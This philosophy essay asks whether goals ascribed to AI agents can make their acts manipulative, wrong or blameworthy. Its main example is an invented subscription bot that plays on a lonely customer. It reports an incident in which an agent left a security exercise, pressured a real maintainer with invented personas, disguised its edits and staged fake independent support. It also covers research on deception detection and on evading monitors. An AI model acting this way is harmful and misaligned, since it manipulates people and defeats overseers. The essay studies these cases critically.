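# Can goals ascribed to AI systems on predictive grounds make their acts wrong and the systems blameworthy?

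## The question, its terms and an example case

An ascribed goal is a goal that people attribute to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour well. Engineers, journalists and ordinary users often ascribe goals to AI systems, saying, for example, that a chess program wants to protect its queen or that a sales bot is trying to close a deal. This often works for predicting what the system will do next, but it is much less clear how much such a goal should count in a moral judgement. Suppose an AI system sways someone's decision, and the best way to predict the system is to treat it as aiming to sway her. The system may have manipulated and wronged her, or she may have been harmed in roughly the way people are harmed by a badly built staircase, where nobody's aims are involved except perhaps the builder's. In either case, it is a separate question whether blaming the system makes sense.

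### Language model agents

A language model on its own assigns probabilities to text. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a probability distribution p_θ(x) over sequences x = (x_1, …, x_T). Each x_t is a token (a word or a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given some text, the model predicts what is likely to come next.

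Developers first fit those numbers to a very large body of text. Then they usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. A "reward" here is only a score. If a company scores each conversation by whether the customer still has a subscription when it ends, training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that tend to keep customers. Nobody at the company has to write those replies or know which ones they are.

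Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions memory, a computer interface and web browsers, and lists customer service among the existing uses. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* distinguishes agents from ordinary automation, which can also contain a language model. In ordinary automation the developer splits the task into fixed steps beforehand, while in an agent the model's outputs determine each next step, based on feedback from the environment. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents operate "with little to no human oversight".

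A language model agent, as the term is used here, is a language model set up to take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or using software, to complete a task. This loose definition is enough for a moral question. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used a stricter one that required autonomy, complex goals, direct effects on the environment and generality, so it would probably have excluded a bot that only handles cancellations.

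Goal-words appear throughout these definitions, but little can be inferred from their use. Staufer and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing human-like intentionality to the systems. This is close to instrumentalism, the view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified if it helps predict what the system does, and that doing so implies nothing further about the system's inner states.

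### Three ways to predict a machine

The standard account of how such ascriptions work comes from Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett considered someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. The player can choose from three strategies, which Dennett called stances.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the input energies through the circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The physical stance is still the right one for breakdowns ("it won't work with all that flood water in it"). From the design stance, she ignores the physics and relies on knowing the program. She assumes that every part works as it should and follows the instructions through to the move. From the intentional stance, she treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs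 and desires. She works out the best move given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information (the position, and perhaps the fact that she cannot see four moves ahead), and predicts that the machine will make it.

Dennett thought that even in 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a player's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human opponent. This approach, the intentional stance, fails where the program has a flaw, and it gives no clear answer where the goals do not single out one best move. It can still be useful in the second case. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, observed that a typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and that the intentional stance can be used to identify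 those few.

A thermostat shows how little it takes for the stance to apply. One can say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer, and so turns on the boiler. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but he pointed out that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, because the same mechanism connected to different devices would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. An engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need to talk about beliefs, but the chess player who stops doing so will probably lose the game.

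There must be some lower limit on what counts as having goals, or everything would have them. Dennett's example is a lectern, which one could describe as wanting above all to remain at the centre of the civilised world. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay where it is, so ascribing this desire to it adds no predictive power. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a related point about animals. An animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food identifies what they have in common.

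Language model agents look more like the chess computer than the thermostat. An observer who knows only that the model predicts text can say very little about what it will do when a customer asks to cancel. If the observer supposes that the model has the goal of keeping the customer, they can expect it to offer a discount and, if the customer declines, to try something else. Whether supposing a goal improves prediction in a given case needs testing.

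Taking the intentional stance towards a system does not imply a moral judgement about it. Dennett called the decision to adopt the stance "pragmatic", and said that we take it towards chess computers regardless of whether they are conscious or belong to the community of moral agents. In the same paper he said that his definition was not a claim that such systems really have beliefs and desires. Ten years later he held that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Philosophers still dispute whether ascribed goals are real, and whether they amount to genuine intentions, which a system has whether or not anyone finds it useful to ascribe them.

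### A rough definition of manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that neither forces its target nor rationally persuades her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants and is unwilling to coerce her. He can still make her feel guilty, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she goes her own way. The entry also takes an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but finds it awkward to resist and takes it for the sake of the relationship.

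The rough definition is so broad that it identifies only possible cases of manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview is neither force nor argument, and neither is showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does. Yet it would be odd to call dressing up manipulation, and the pictures are not obviously manipulative either. Accounts of manipulation differ on what the definition should add, in particular on whether the influencer must have an aim. Establishing that an act is manipulative also does not settle whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separate questions. The obvious reason to separate them is that some manipulation may not be wrong, such as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

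### Harm, wrong act, wronging and culpability

Everyday complaints mix up four things that a judge has to keep separate. An example without a machine helps to distinguish them. A nurse checks the label on a vial twice, then injects the contents into a patient whose chart calls for the drug named on the label. Someone in the pharmacy has carelessly mislabeled the vial, which contains a different drug, and the patient spends a week in intensive care.

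The week in intensive care is a harm, meaning a setback to someone's interests, whatever caused it. It would be the same harm if the vial had held the right drug and the patient had an allergy nobody could have foreseen.

A wrong act is one that breaks a moral requirement. The careless labelling was wrong, and would have been even if the patient had felt no ill effects. It is harder to say whether the nurse acted wrongly. Some people will say she did, because nurses must not give patients drugs that poison them and she gave him one. Others will say she can only be morally required to act well on what she could have known, and she did so.

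To wrong someone is to break a duty owed to that person, who then has a complaint. Unlike a stranger who reads about the case, the patient can demand an explanation and an apology in his own name. Some wrong acts may wrong no one in particular. For example, a pharmacist who dumps expired drugs into a river may have broken a requirement without breaking a duty to any one person downstream.

Culpability is being blameworthy for an act. The nurse is not culpable, even if her act was wrong. Her ignorance, after proper checks, is an excuse, which removes blame for this one act but leaves her a responsible agent who could be blameworthy for the next. A toddler who pulls out the patient's drip needs no excuse because he has an exemption, a fact about him that means he is not blameworthy for his acts in general.

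The same distinctions apply to manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation sometimes benefits its target and still seems wrong. It would also be strange for a theory to imply that children cannot manipulate, even if their age makes them less blameworthy.

### The subscription case

In an invented case, a woman rings a company to cancel a subscription. In an earlier call she mentioned that she has been lonely. A voice on the line tells her that it will be hurt if she leaves. She hesitates, keeps the subscription, and pays for six more months of a service she did not want. Only the speaker changes from one version of the case to the next.

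In version A the speaker is a language model agent. The company trained it to retain customers by rewarding it for conversations that ended with the customer still subscribed. It can read the notes on her account, offer discounts and process the cancellation. Nobody wrote the sentence about being hurt. Training made such sentences more likely because customers who heard them tended to stay.

In version B, the speaker is a human clerk who has read the same notes and gets a bonus for each customer he keeps. He will not be hurt if she leaves, but he wants the bonus and guesses that a lonely person will find the sentence hard to dismiss.

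In version C, the speaker is a recorded message that plays to everyone who presses the key for cancellations. Years ago a contractor copied the text from a template to fill a gap in the phone menu. No one chose the wording for its effect or has looked at that effect since.

In all three versions the sentence fits the rough definition. It does not force her, since she can repeat her request, and it has no bearing on whether the service is worth the money. In version B the appeal to hurt is a bogus reason to stay, although another person's hurt can be a good reason, as it is between friends. The case leaves open whether an AI agent could be hurt, but it stipulates that training favoured the sentence for its results, whether or not it was true.

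Version C corresponds to the lectern, because supposing that the recording wants to keep callers predicts nothing that a person could not predict from knowing that it is a recording. A and C also differ in a way that may matter more. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post that defends a concept of manipulation without intention, counts behaviour as manipulative only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour exists. The tendency of such sentences to keep people subscribed helps explain why the agent in version A produces them, but explains nothing in version C. Customers may be unable to tell the agent from the clerk, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they surveyed do not disclose by default that they are AI.

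### The two inferences and the questions for a judge

Two inferences need testing. Both start from the premise that we best predict the agent in version A by ascribing to it the goal of keeping customers.

The inference to wrongful manipulation adds that the agent told the customer it would be hurt, that saying so served the goal, and that the agent neither forced nor persuaded her. It concludes that the agent wrongfully manipulated her. The inference is incomplete. If manipulation requires an intention, it needs an argument that an ascribed goal is enough to count as one. The goal may be irrelevant if manipulation requires no intention. The inference also needs an argument that the manipulation, if it was manipulation, was wrong.

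The inference to blame goes from the same premise to the conclusion that the agent is culpable for what it did. This conclusion also requires that the agent has no excuse and that it is the kind of thing that can be blamed, like the nurse and unlike the toddler. So a judge could, without contradiction, accept that the agent manipulated the customer but refuse to blame it.

Someone who has to decide the case meets these questions, roughly in this order:

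1. Does ascribing the goal of keeping customers predict what the agent does better than the alternatives?
2. If it does, is a goal of that kind enough for moral judgement, or does moral judgement need a genuine intention?
3. Was the influence on the customer manipulation, or was it only harmful?
4. Was the act wrong, even if its author cannot be blamed for it?
5. Was the customer wronged, whatever the speaker's mind was like?
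6. Can the system itself be blamed, so that resenting it would be fitting?
7. Who else must answer for what happened?

Answering "no" to a question near the top of the list does not settle all the questions below it. Even if the agent turns out to have no goal worth ascribing, the customer has still paid for six months because of a sentence she heard from a company's system, and someone still has to decide whether she has a complaint and against whom.

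## Testing whether the system is best predicted as having the goal

Anyone who says that the agent in version A wants to keep customers is making a prediction about future calls, which other people can test. The lonely customer's call is weak evidence on its own, because several quite different explanations fit the transcript and a judge cannot choose between them without more evidence.

### The procedure

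The tester first states the goal narrowly enough that the statement could turn out to be wrong. "The agent wants what is best for the company" would fit almost any transcript. "The agent aims to prevent cancellations" is better because it implies that the agent will drop methods that are failing and won't try to retain people who have no plans to cancel.

The tester also has to check four rival explanations. The agent may only be copying a style. Its training text contains plenty of affectionate talk, and if it produces such phrases whenever a conversation gets personal, it should also produce them when a customer calls to change her address. It may be playing a role. If the company's prompt (the standing text that the model receives before each call) describes a clingy character called Sunny, then replacing Sunny with a brisk character should end the talk of hurt, and nothing should take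 its place. It may be following an operator's instruction to keep customers by any means. If so, deleting the instruction should end all the attempts. The behaviour may also be due to chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a strange sentence can appear once in several hundred calls for no particular reason. The tester has to repeat the same call many times to check for this.

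These explanations can overlap. While an agent is following an instruction to keep customers, it behaves much like one that has the goal without the instruction, and ascribing the goal to it may be sensible. Deleting the instruction then shows where the goal came from, which matters when deciding who is accountable for the call.

Before running any tests, the tester should write down how likely each explanation makes each result. Otherwise, whatever the agent does, someone can say that it wanted to keep the customer and went about it badly. Assigning probabilities in advance prevents this, because making one result likely means making the others unlikely. The tester then varies one condition at a time, runs each version many times and compares how well the explanations predicted the results. A small advantage may not be enough, since the philosopher Christian List requires an explanation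 in terms of agency to be clearly superior to the alternatives.

The last step is to say how far the result extends. Tests on English-speaking callers, with one prompt and one version of the model, are weak evidence of how the system will behave after the company changes the prompt or the model.

### Invented numbers for version A

Suppose the tester compares the hypothesis that the agent aims to prevent cancellations with the hypothesis that it only copies warm phrases. In the first test, the tester rewrites the account notes to describe the customer as short of money instead of lonely. In the second, the customer replies that she doesn't care whether the agent is hurt. In the third, a lonely customer rings only to change her address.

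| Result | Probability if the agent aims to prevent cancellations | Probability if it only copies warm phrases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It offers the customer who is short of money a discount and does not mention hurt | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 |
| It tries something else once the appeal to hurt has failed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| It does not mention hurt to the customer changing her address | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

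All three results occur. If the tests are independent, the ratios multiply, and 2.67 × 7 × 4.5 is 84. The results are 84 times as probable if the agent has the goal as they are if it is copying. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × likelihood ratio.

A tester who began with odds of 1 to 4 on the goal hypothesis (a 20% chance) ends with odds of 84 to 4, or 21 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%.

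The figure is sensitive to the starting odds and to the assumption that the test results are independent. A tester who started at odds of 1 to 100 would end at 46%. If an agent that passes the second test is bound to pass the third, the third result adds nothing, the ratio drops to about 19, and the original tester ends at 82%.

The calculation also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is right, so it can't account for an explanation missing from the table. Even if the 95% figure were sound, it would only be about how the agent behaves, and an instrumentalist could accept it without believing anything about the agent's internal workings. The three tests don't address whether the agent has a genuine intention or whether its influence on the customer was manipulation.

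### Incentives, intent and reflexes

By stipulation, training in version A rewarded keeping customers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) calls this an incentive. Following earlier work with causal diagrams, it says a system has an incentive to influence something when a path runs from the system's actions, through that thing, to the system's reward. Here the path runs from the agent's reply, through the customer's decision, to the score. But a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it was trained too little or because training settled on some other behaviour.

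Carroll and colleagues used "intent" to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if, when it performs the behaviour, people can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They added that they were not making a claim about the system's moral status and that designers remain responsible for safety. The phrase "can understand it" puts the definition close to Dennett's stance. But the definition does not settle what such an understanding requires, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that there was no consensus on this.

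Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended, roughly, if the agent performed it, had other options, and could not expect a better result from any of them, given its own beliefs and preferences. Ashton's most basic definition has four conditions: the system has alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that the action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The agent in version A plausibly meets most of these. It could have processed the cancellation, it can tell whether the customer cancels, and training rewarded keeping customers. It is much harder to establish whether the agent foresees that talk of hurt will keep the customer, because nobody can simply look up what a language model expects to happen.

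Kenton and colleagues offer a definition that is easier to test. An agent, roughly, is a system that would change how it acts if its actions came to have different effects. If talk of hurt started to drive customers away and the company retrained the agent under those conditions, the sentence would presumably disappear. That would be weak evidence of planning, since natural selection adapts camouflage in much the same way. It would be stronger evidence if the agent dropped the sentence during a single call, after hearing that the sentence had annoyed the customer.

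Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, build on this difference by adapting a scale that Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals in 1986. A stick insect deceives passively and can't stop. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by reflex. A poker player is at the top of the scale if she bluffs because of what the bluff will make her opponent believe, and would act differently if she thought the opponent would see through it. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be at either of the top two levels. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably only learned that whining gets the door opened.

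The subscription agent could be like the dog, a rival hypothesis that the table left out. Training may have produced a set of reflexes, such as talking of hurt to lonely customers who want to cancel and offering a discount to poor ones. Such an agent would pass the first and third tests about as often as one with the goal, so only the second test, where the customer is unmoved, separates them. If the reflex hypothesis gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 for passing the three tests, the likelihood ratio in favour of the goal is 7 instead of 84. Prior odds of 1 to 4 then become 7 to 4, a probability of about 64%.

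There is also some reason to favour the reflex before any testing. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language. It might have been planning to conceal something from the monitor, but Smith and colleagues thought a reflex more likely because the training was so narrow. They still wanted further investigation. Training an agent only to handle cancellations is narrow too. A tester who takes the worry seriously should devote most of the budget to variants of the second test, such as one where the customer remarks that companies always say this sort of thing.

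### Shifting beliefs and role-play

All these tests change the agent's situation and assume that the tester knows what the agent then believes. Smith and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that assumption.

One is role-play, in which a model says false things as an actor does, without trying to fool the audience. A prompt from MASK, a published test of honesty in models, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but it wrote the answer as fiction and described itself snapping to attention. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly answered that they were unconvincing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often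 suggested that the writer was a safety researcher. Smith and colleagues concede that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion. Still, a staged call to the subscription line could lead the system to play a pushy salesman that real customers would never hear, so testers should base their calls on real ones.

The other reason is that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer, and found it very hard to make it give up the claim. Gemini gave up the claim more readily when it had only been asked to "pretend" to be Qwen, and in the MASK scenarios, telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity. They concluded that the plain statement had probably changed the model's belief about itself, so that it wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen.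 For version A, this means a tester can't settle the matter by asking the agent in a separate chat whether software has feelings. Even if the agent says no there, it may have been treating something else as true during the phone call.

Sometimes a system appears deceptive when it is following instructions clumsily. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help him build a weapon, and demanded a single-letter reply. The model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which a system trying to mislead him would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues think the model's tendency to refuse conflicted with the instruction to answer in that format.

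As a remedy, they recommend putting the model in closely related situations, trying to change its beliefs, and measuring the effect on its actions. They accept that a model's chain of thought (the text it writes out before acting) is good evidence when it states a plan to deceive. The absence of a stated plan is much weaker evidence that there is none, because models do not always write down what drives their answers.

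### The maintainer incident

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case to which a judge could apply this procedure. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had set agents a security exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters turned off. An agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project. It also invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

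The goal hypothesis is that the agent pressed the maintainer in order to complete the exercise. The rival hypothesis, that the agent was only copying a style, predicts its behavior poorly. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report on his weblog, including a summary of the agent's reasoning in which it planned to delay a supporting message from a second account so that the support would seem independent. On Smith and colleagues' scale, this planning is closer to the poker player than to the opossum.

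The operator's instruction explains more. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming in AI, stresses that agents repeatedly took useful routes which nobody had authorised. They differ mostly in emphasis. The goal of solving the exercise came from UK AISI, but nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, or specifically told it not to. A faulty prompt gave some agents the impression that no permitted solution existed, but UK AISI found that the behaviour also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed. So the instruction explains the end the agent pursued but not the means it chose.

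Chance played some part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in nine of 43 runs. But Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Chance may have decided whether a run reached that point, but Mythos 5 behaved fairly consistently from there.

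Role-play is the most serious rival explanation, because the agent often described the maintainer as part of the exercise. In its August report, the institute could not say how far the agent believed this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the role-play explanation by editing what the agent knew. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its change, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the agent continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether going ahead would do harm.

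If the agent had gone ahead only because it believed the maintainer was fictional, this evidence should have stopped it. With about four edits, it began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with sixteen edits, it attacked in every sample. It mostly stopped only when the summary also contained a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The best prediction seems to be that the agent will pursue the exercise with little regard for whether the people in its way are real, but will usually obey an explicit prohibition.

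The agent said under questioning that the maintainer was real, but that may not show what it believed when it acted, since Smith and colleagues warn against carrying a belief from one context to another. Anthropic mistakenly ascribed the opposite belief in some earlier incidents, when it reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the models had said. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 had noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not. A judge can therefore ascribe the goal and leave open what the system believed.

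The agent's mistakes are also evidence that it had the goal. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from the models' answers, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI from a file that any human user of AI coding tools might have. All 15 favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. Honest confusion would probably produce some errors in the other direction, although a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook.

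All of this evidence comes from security exercises, and the replays were simulations, which a model may detect. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this experiment for that reason. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also reports the institute's caution that written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove a model's actions. The results support a prediction about Mythos 5 on difficult security tasks with its filters off, but they provide very little evidence about how an agent will treat a lonely customer on the telephone.

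### What has the goal

"The agent" in version A could mean the model, which may be handling thousands of calls at once. It could mean one running instance, which is the copy that took this customer's call, together with its prompt, her account notes and the conversation so far. Or it could mean the character the model is playing, such as Sunny, who says she will be hurt.

Different instances of one model can behave as if they believed different things. Anthropic took pieces of evidence from one of the earlier incidents and showed them to fresh instances of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the history. The fresh instances were much more likely than the instance in the incident to read the evidence as signs of a real system. The mistaken belief, if it was one, therefore belongs to that run and not to Mythos 5 in general. The same is true of the plan to press the maintainer, since Mythos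 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of the 43 runs. One can ascribe to the model only a tendency to form such plans under certain conditions.

However, instances do not have clear boundaries. Järviniemi and colleagues changed what an instance "knew" by editing a page of text. UK AISI also found that one agent had publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The agent may have been seeking help with its own run, or the goal may be best described as getting the exercise solved by any copy.

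A different difficulty arises when a model plays a character. Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which might trade on a confidential tip and then lie to its boss about it. When Alpha lies, it deceives the boss, but it is unclear whether the model deceives anyone, because the boss is fictional and the researcher who wrote the scene knows it. Unlike the researcher, the customer in version A has not been told that she is talking to a character, so even if the goal belongs only to Sunny, she is still the person Sunny's efforts work on.

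A tester can narrow down what has the goal by changing the character and keeping everything else the same. If the system stops trying to keep customers when Sunny is replaced, the goal was part of the role. If it keeps trying under a brisk character, it makes more sense to ascribe the goal to the instance, and if it also does so under other companies' prompts, to the model. For a single customer's complaint, the instance is the natural place to start, since she dealt with that. A claim about the model would take a great many calls to support, and the company is much better placed to run them than she is.

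## Whether moral judgement needs a genuine intention

Suppose the tests show that "it aims to prevent cancellations" predicts the behaviour of the agent in version A better than any rival explanation does. Most people would condemn the clerk in version B largely for what he intended. The clerk presumably has his intention whether or not anyone finds it useful to ascribe it to him. It is less clear that the agent has its goal in the same way, so the goal may not give us the same grounds for condemning the agent.

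A judge could doubt that the agent really has a goal, and suspect that talk of goals is just a convenient way to summarise its behaviour. Or she could accept that it has a goal but doubt that this is enough to make it responsible, since cats have goals too and nobody holds a cat responsible for killing a bird. The second doubt is much harder to answer.

### How real an ascribed goal is

A plain instrumentalist thinks of the agent's goal the way a surveyor measuring a garden thinks of the earth's flatness. The surveyor gets the right answers by treating the earth as flat, without being committed to its being flat.

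One can rely on the intentional stance and still claim more than this. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, divides theories of belief and desire into deep and shallow ones. On a deep theory, a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and causes behaviour in the right way. On a shallow theory, it is a disposition of the whole system, like conscientiousness. A conscientious person turns up on time and checks her work, but nobody expects a separate part of her brain to do this. Dennett's theory is shallow, but he did not think that desires exist only in the interpreter's mind. In "Real Patterns" (1991), as Frankish reports, he held that an interpreter can pick up on a real pattern in what the system does, a view he called mild realism.

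In version A, the pattern might be that the agent varies its words and offers across thousands of calls, but what it says nearly always makes a cancellation less likely, and when one method fails it tries another. The calls would have this in common even if nobody ever read the transcripts. For a mild realist, having the goal just is behaving this way, and there is no further question about whether the agent really has it.

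List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, favours a firmer realism about agency than Dennett's. He worries that Dennett's definition makes agency seem to depend on the interpreter, so he treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity consists in the success of their explanations. Because evidence can mislead, List's view allows that a system could be predictable as goal-directed without being goal-directed, and that examining its internal workings might show this.

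### List's three conditions

List's subject is free will, which he defines without mentioning morality. A system has it, perhaps with some fine-tuning of the definition, if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency.** It can act in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action it could take.
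3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Her intention to vote yes is the difference-making cause if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would have raised her arm with it in similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons usually isn't, because she would still have raised her arm if a few of them had fired differently. To apply this test to version A, one would ask whether the agent would still have talked of hurt if it had not been aiming to keep the customer.

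List argues that a computer can meet the condition about alternatives even if the complete state of its hardware, including whatever supplies its random numbers, fixes its next output. He thinks that what is possible depends on the level of description. Only one output is possible given every detail of the hardware, but several are possible given only the facts used to explain the system's behaviour as an agent's, such as its goals and information. He thinks this coarser description is the relevant one for choice, both in machines and in people, whose brains may be deterministic too.

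List does not want the definition of free will to cover everything that optimises. A chess computer can be described as considering the legal moves and choosing the one its objective function ranks highest. It can also be described, without mentioning choice, as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, and List finds this explanation about as adequate and by some standards simpler. He says much the same of a thermostat. He would ascribe free will only where treating the system as a choosing agent is clearly the better explanation, as it often is with people. An AI system could qualify if it were too complex for other explanations to be practical.

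This is the least convincing part of List's account. Dennett's chess player could not have used the rule, because nobody can write out the right move for every position. The rule can be stated briefly as "make the move that the objective function ranks highest", but List concedes in a footnote that a description which needs the objective function may not have eliminated choice. Once the random numbers are fixed, a language model is also a fixed rule, from text to next token. Both systems therefore have such a rule, so the difference between them has to be in how usable it is, which is a matter of degree. If a short list of reflexes accounts for the calls in version A, the agent falls on the chess computer's side of List's line, but it may not if it keeps finding new ways to retain customers when the old ones fail.

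List says that all three conditions are necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral cognition. Great apes, for example, plausibly have free will in his sense, but he thinks that non-human animals largely lack moral cognition.

### The case for real beliefs and desires

Frankish applied the intentional stance to ChatGPT 3.5. He asked it where the novelist Balzac was married, whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and which town a reader called Sally should visit to see where her favourite author had married. The answers all fitted the belief that the wedding took place in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and Frankish doubts that anyone could have predicted them without ascribing that belief to the model. (In another trial, it answered Paris.) He concludes that language models have a great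 many beliefs but only one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game by giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. In his view, a model has no needs that informing or persuading someone would serve, and the desire to play explains its behaviour as well as a desire to inform or persuade would.

That verdict doesn't carry over easily to version A. A cooperative speaker who hears that a customer wants to cancel will cancel the subscription, and won't claim to have feelings without good evidence that it has them. The agent didn't cancel, and it claimed to have feelings without such evidence, so the chat game is a poor predictor of its behaviour. Frankish could say that the agent is playing a different game, which it wins if the customer stays. But then the one desire he allows it is a desire that the customer stay, or something very hard to tell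 apart from that.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge explanations by accuracy, power (whether an explanation makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances) and tractability (how easily one can derive them). If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks about Lu, the model might answer that Lu holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would go through the training data and the model's parameters, and nobody could work out the answer that way. Supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history gives much the same prediction at once.

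Their more unusual evidence concerns names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state some facts. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, so the name presumably refers to Robespierre. If nobody in the training text uses the name for Robespierre, the reference can't have come from there. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone because whoever introduces it intends it to. If the model has intentions, they can explain the reference. If it has none, the reference must come from the intentions of somebody else, such as the people who rated its answers in training, built it, wrote the prompt or read the reply.

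Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with each of these. Readers are the most promising candidates, but a theory that relies on what readers can learn counts too many things as uses of words. If a species of frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using the English word. Lederman and Mahowald count the names as some evidence that models have intentions, and accept that one could instead deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Even if models have such intentions, intending a name to refer to Robespierre is very different from intending to play on a customer's loneliness.

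In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find a strong case that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. In one of the experiments they rely on, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained a separate program to work out the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The program classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model had apparently formed a representation of a board that nobody had described to it. Other researchers have suggested that the model uses thousands of narrow rules to turn the state of the board into a move, which would make its play more like a collection of reflexes than the pursuit of a goal.

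The best evidence that AI systems have dispositions to act comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three points against this evidence: users supply the goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and, as the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued, the usual training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. An agent's apparent goals might therefore be a patchwork of tendencies from different sources.

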